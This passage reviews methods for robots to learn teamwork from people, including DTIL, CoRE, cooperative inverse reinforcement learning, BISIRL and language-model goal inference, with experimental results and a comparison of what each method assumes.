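DTIL beat behaviour cloning and MA-GAIL in every task, but the method without subtasks often did just as well. In the StarCraft battles, both methods won 47% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% for the two expert teams. DTIL therefore seems to earn more task reward than the older methods mostly because of IQ-Learn. The subtasks made a clear difference only with two work sites. In the flood rescue, both methods scored higher than the experts' average, perhaps because they settled on one of the better strategies in a mixed set of demonstrations.

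The subtasks are more useful for understanding a teammate. With 20% of the labels, DTIL identified the current subtask 78% of the time when moving boxes, compared with 25% for guessing. BTIL identified it about 90% of the time, but its own policies failed at the same task, scoring −150. BTIL learns only from the recorded demonstrations, so its policies have no data for states the demonstrators never visited.

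### Robots that coordinate without a reward

In *CoRE*, Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to imitate demonstrations from many tasks and many robot arms, then ran a copy of it on each robot. Each copy receives only its own robot's camera images and joint positions. It isn't told the task or which robot it controls, and the robots don't send each other messages.

A robot in a handover has to hold the object, then offer it, then let go. To keep these behaviours separate, CoRE's network has four small branches, and a router mixes two of them for each planned action. During training, CoRE runs each branch on recorded situations and trains the router to favour the branches whose predictions are closest to the demonstrated actions. In a task where four simulated robots pass an object along a line, this step raised the success rate from 15% to 94% of trials.

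On RoboFactory, a set of five simulated tasks for two to four robots, CoRE succeeded in 84.2% of trials, and a central controller that saw every robot's colour images succeeded in 90.4%. CoRE also used depth images, so its 72.4% success rate without them is the fairer comparison. Local views seriously hurt performance in only some tasks. When four robots had to set up a photograph, CoRE succeeded in 29 of 100 trials and the central controller in 96.

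With two physical arms and 30 demonstrations per task, CoRE succeeded in 91.3% of trials across five tasks, such as assembling a box and carrying a pan together. CHORUS, which also runs copies of one policy but gives each copy its robot's identity, succeeded in 56%. Zhou and colleagues then disrupted one arm. When that arm paused for a second after every two seconds of work, the pair assembled the box in 22 of 30 trials with CoRE and four with CHORUS. When one arm moved at a quarter of its normal speed, the pair placed the pan in 17 trials with CoRE and one with CHORUS.

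Tolerating a slow partner would be valuable for a robot working beside a person, but both arms ran the same policy and no people took part. CoRE also assumes that each robot's view gives it enough evidence to choose the right action. A robot can see that its partner has stopped moving, but not whether the partner has judged an onion to be bad.

### When is copying enough?

Copying the team should be enough if the robot will do the same job under the same conditions, the recordings cover the situations it will meet, and its partners behave like the recorded ones. Methods such as Co-GAIL and DTIL relax the last condition slightly, because they can recognise any strategy that occurs in the recordings.

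A reward should help when something changes that the recordings don't cover. At the conveyor, with a collision scored at −5, reaching was worthwhile beside a partner who reached 10% of the time. Suppose a heavier robot arm makes a collision as bad as −20. Someone can change that number in the reward and retrain the robot. It will then hold back, because reaching now has an expected score of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, compared with 0.1 for holding back. A copied policy has no collision score to change, so it would keep reaching until someone recorded new demonstrations with the heavier arm.

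A reward also makes it possible to judge choices that nobody demonstrated. Seo and colleagues combined BTIL's model of a team with a known common reward to build an automatic coach. The coach tracks each member's probable destination and can recommend a better one, but each interruption has a cost c. It tries to maximise

J = Σ (rₜ − c zₜ)

where zₜ is 1 if it interrupts at time t and 0 otherwise. If Alice and Rob are waiting at different boxes, the behaviour model can predict how long they will stay there. Only the reward can show whether the delay is bad enough to justify interrupting them. The coach improved the performance of simulated teams, but its designers gave it the reward.

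Most of the evidence for these advantages of a learned reward comes from outside human-robot teams, as with the traffic signals and the Arctic ships, which were much simpler to model than two people at a belt. In simulated navigation, MA-AIRL, which recovers a reward, did only slightly better than MA-GAIL, which doesn't. Nobody appears to have published the decisive experiment, which would train both kinds of method on the same human team, change the belt or the partner, and compare a robot retrained on the learned reward with one that kept its copied policy.

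### A partner who knows the reward

A person who works with the robot while it learns no longer has to act as if unobserved. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this interaction as a game. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, the human's and robot's actions, and a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward, R.

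The robot's goal is then to earn reward for the person. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn that the person wants coffee, without trying to get coffee for itself. This goal also gives the person a reason to teach, because a robot that has learned θ earns more reward for both of them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a game about office supplies to illustrate teaching. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

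Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer that staples are more valuable and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

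For any θ, starting with one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51, and starting with two staples gives 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ). By symmetry, starting with two paperclips gives 92θ. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

This is why an optimal solution to the game differs from passive IRL. IRL is the robot's best response to a person who ignores it, but a person working with a robot that uses IRL can do better by teaching it. If the robot mistook the teaching for ordinary expert behaviour, it would estimate θ as 0.5 for everyone in that range. The mistake is harmless here, since 50 of each is the right choice for all of them. But if a later robot used the same estimate and could make 95 of one kind, it would still make 50 of each for a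 person with θ = 0.45, although 95 staples would be worth 52.25 to that person, compared with 50.

A second test used a simulated robot on a grid with several areas of high or low reward. The person steered for the first half, and the robot then acted alone from a random position. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teaching demonstration also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random reward functions, robots given teaching demonstrations earned significantly more reward. They did best if they assumed the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it assumes the behaviour is random, and one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path.

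The people in these tests were simulated, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such robots to start teaching this way. If sorters recorded for a method such as Dec-AIRL know that a robot will learn from them, they may exaggerate how they turn an onion over or make room for each other. An algorithm that assumes they are working normally could then treat the exaggeration as part of the reward.

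### Making the game solvable

The cooperative game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it reduces to a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state combines the world state with θ. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ. However, a standard planner still has to search the exponentially many ways of assigning a human action to each possible reward.

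The generalised Bellman update is how Malik and colleagues avoided this search in the cooking game. A planner that works backwards from the end of the task already knows how the robot's plan σ would continue after each human action. For each θ, it can therefore work out the value of every human action and keep the best one:

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) α_σ′(s′)

Here s includes θ, α_σ(s) is the value of following σ from s, and σ′ is how the plan continues after aᴴ. With two ingredients, this cut planning time from 4.4 seconds to 0.07 for two recipes and from 395 seconds to 0.11 for three. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than a third of a second even for six.

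The update can also replace the best human action with a softmax over the actions, so the planner no longer has to assume a perfectly rational person. Whether the person teaches the robot matters more. In a version with four recipes, the team made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated person chose actions with the robot's learning in mind. When the simulated person ignored the robot's learning, the team succeeded about 70% of the time if that person was otherwise rational and about 40% if not.

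The robot also has to know that it is being taught. In one solution, a person who wants a sandwich signals this by doing nothing, because someone who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. The same pause from a distracted person would not indicate which meal they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what the robot should infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. In a small pilot, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that people do teach this way, but they describe the evidence as very preliminary.

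Most early studies of such games had about ten possible rewards or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰, so it can include goals closer to those of real users, but the person must still know what the team wants. Two sorters who share a belt by habit may be unable to say, or deliberately show, how bad a collision is compared with a missed blemish.

### Learning while interacting with a partner who has other goals

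The cooperative game assumes that the person and the robot share one reward. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* drops this assumption. In its method, BISIRL, the learner receives a score for its own reward after each action but has to infer its partner's reward from the partner's behaviour. Each round has three parts:

1. The learner computes a joint policy from its current estimates of both rewards, and plays its own part with the partner.
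2. It adjusts its estimate of the partner's reward to make the partner's responses more probable.
3. It adjusts the parameters of its own reward estimate so that the resulting policy earns a higher true score.

The third part is difficult because when the learner changes its behaviour, the partner responds differently, which changes what the learner infers. BISIRL estimates the combined effect by shifting all the parameters at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, which requires two trials rather than two per parameter.

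In the StarCraft test, two units fight a stronger enemy. One knows the reward and acts as the partner, and the other has to learn. The table also includes a simulation in which a robot and a human navigate around each other with different goals. Both columns show the learner's total reward.

| Method | StarCraft | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards known in advance | 19.01 | −20.22 |
| BISIRL | 18.87 | −21.09 |
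| Cooperative IRL, assuming one shared reward | 18.94 | −54.20 |
| IRL from fixed demonstrations | 17.56 | −101.45 |

In StarCraft, where the two units share a reward, BISIRL did no better than a method that assumed they did. Both did better than learning from fixed demonstrations. In navigation, assuming a shared reward was a serious mistake. BISIRL is therefore most useful when teammates' interests may differ, as with Ben's effort, and less useful when they are known to agree.

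All the partners were simulated, and they responded to each new version of the learner according to their true reward. A person would have to work with a half-trained robot for many rounds, and might change habits slowly or get annoyed. A robot at a conveyor would also need a way to score its own work while it learned.

### Guessing a partner's goal with a language model

Large language models offer a way to predict people's behaviour without recording them first. Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, using a building task based on the game La Boca. A person and a robot arm take turns placing nine coloured pieces on a small grid. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither sees the other's.

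The robot first gives four candidate pictures a probability of 25% each. For each candidate, a language model predicts what a person with that picture would do and compares the predictions with what the partner has done. A picture becomes more probable the better its predictions match. Other calls to the language model plan the robot's moves and handle conversation with the partner. An ordinary program checks every move, so the robot never tries to put a piece where it would have no support.

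Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. The first inferred their picture, the second used the same language model without that step, and the third used a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

| | With inference | Without inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 5.2 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Participants who finished | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
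| Average trust score (68.6 beforehand) | 84.9 | 81.1 | 57.1 |

The 10.2 steps include four attempts that people abandoned in frustration. In simulation, two copies of the reinforcement-learning policy finished the structure every time, in five steps on average, but as with MA-GAIL's handovers, success with a familiar partner did not carry over to people.

The benefit of inferring the picture is much less certain than the benefit of using a language model at all. Inferring the picture saved 1.2 steps on average among five people, and the robot updated its belief only twice per task. People could also tell the robot what they wanted, so the rising probability of the correct picture may partly reflect what they said.

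This method infers a goal but does not learn a reward function. Mangalindan and colleagues specified the team's objective, to match both pictures, and the language model only had to choose among four ways of filling in the missing one. What it learned about one structure would not help with the next. It also couldn't discover how much a partner minds waiting or colliding unless someone listed the possibilities in advance.

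### What each approach needs

The table includes Dec-AIRL for comparison. A "task model" is a set of rules or probabilities for how actions change the state. A method can use it without running a full simulation.

| Method | Joint demonstrations | Simulator or task model | What it assumes about people | Live interaction while learning | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-AIRL | Yes | Simulator | They act near-optimally for a common reward | No | Policies and a common reward |
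| Co-GAIL | Yes | Simulator | Their strategies appear in the recordings | No | A policy that adapts to strategies |
| BTIL | Yes, some with labelled intentions | Task model | Their intentions come from a known list | No | Policies and intentions |
| DTIL | Yes, labels optional | Simulator | Their subtasks come from a known list | No | Policies and subtasks |
| CoRE | Yes, from robots | Neither | Not tested with people | No | One policy for all the robots |
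| Cooperative IRL | No | Task model | They know the reward and choose actions with the robot's learning in mind | Yes | A belief about the shared reward |
| BISIRL | No | Simulator | They respond near-optimally for their own reward | Yes, for many rounds | Both rewards and a joint policy |
| Language-model inference | No | Task model | They act as a language model predicts | Yes | Which listed goal the partner has |

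Learning during the task saves the effort of recording a team, but the person has to put up with the robot's early mistakes, which at a conveyor would include collisions. A robot could avoid most of these mistakes by starting with a policy copied from recordings and using live interaction only to learn what the recordings can't provide, such as which of several known strategies this partner prefers. Co-GAIL already works this way, but it can't respond sensibly to a partner whose strategy is new. A learned reward would have to help with such partners to be worth learning.
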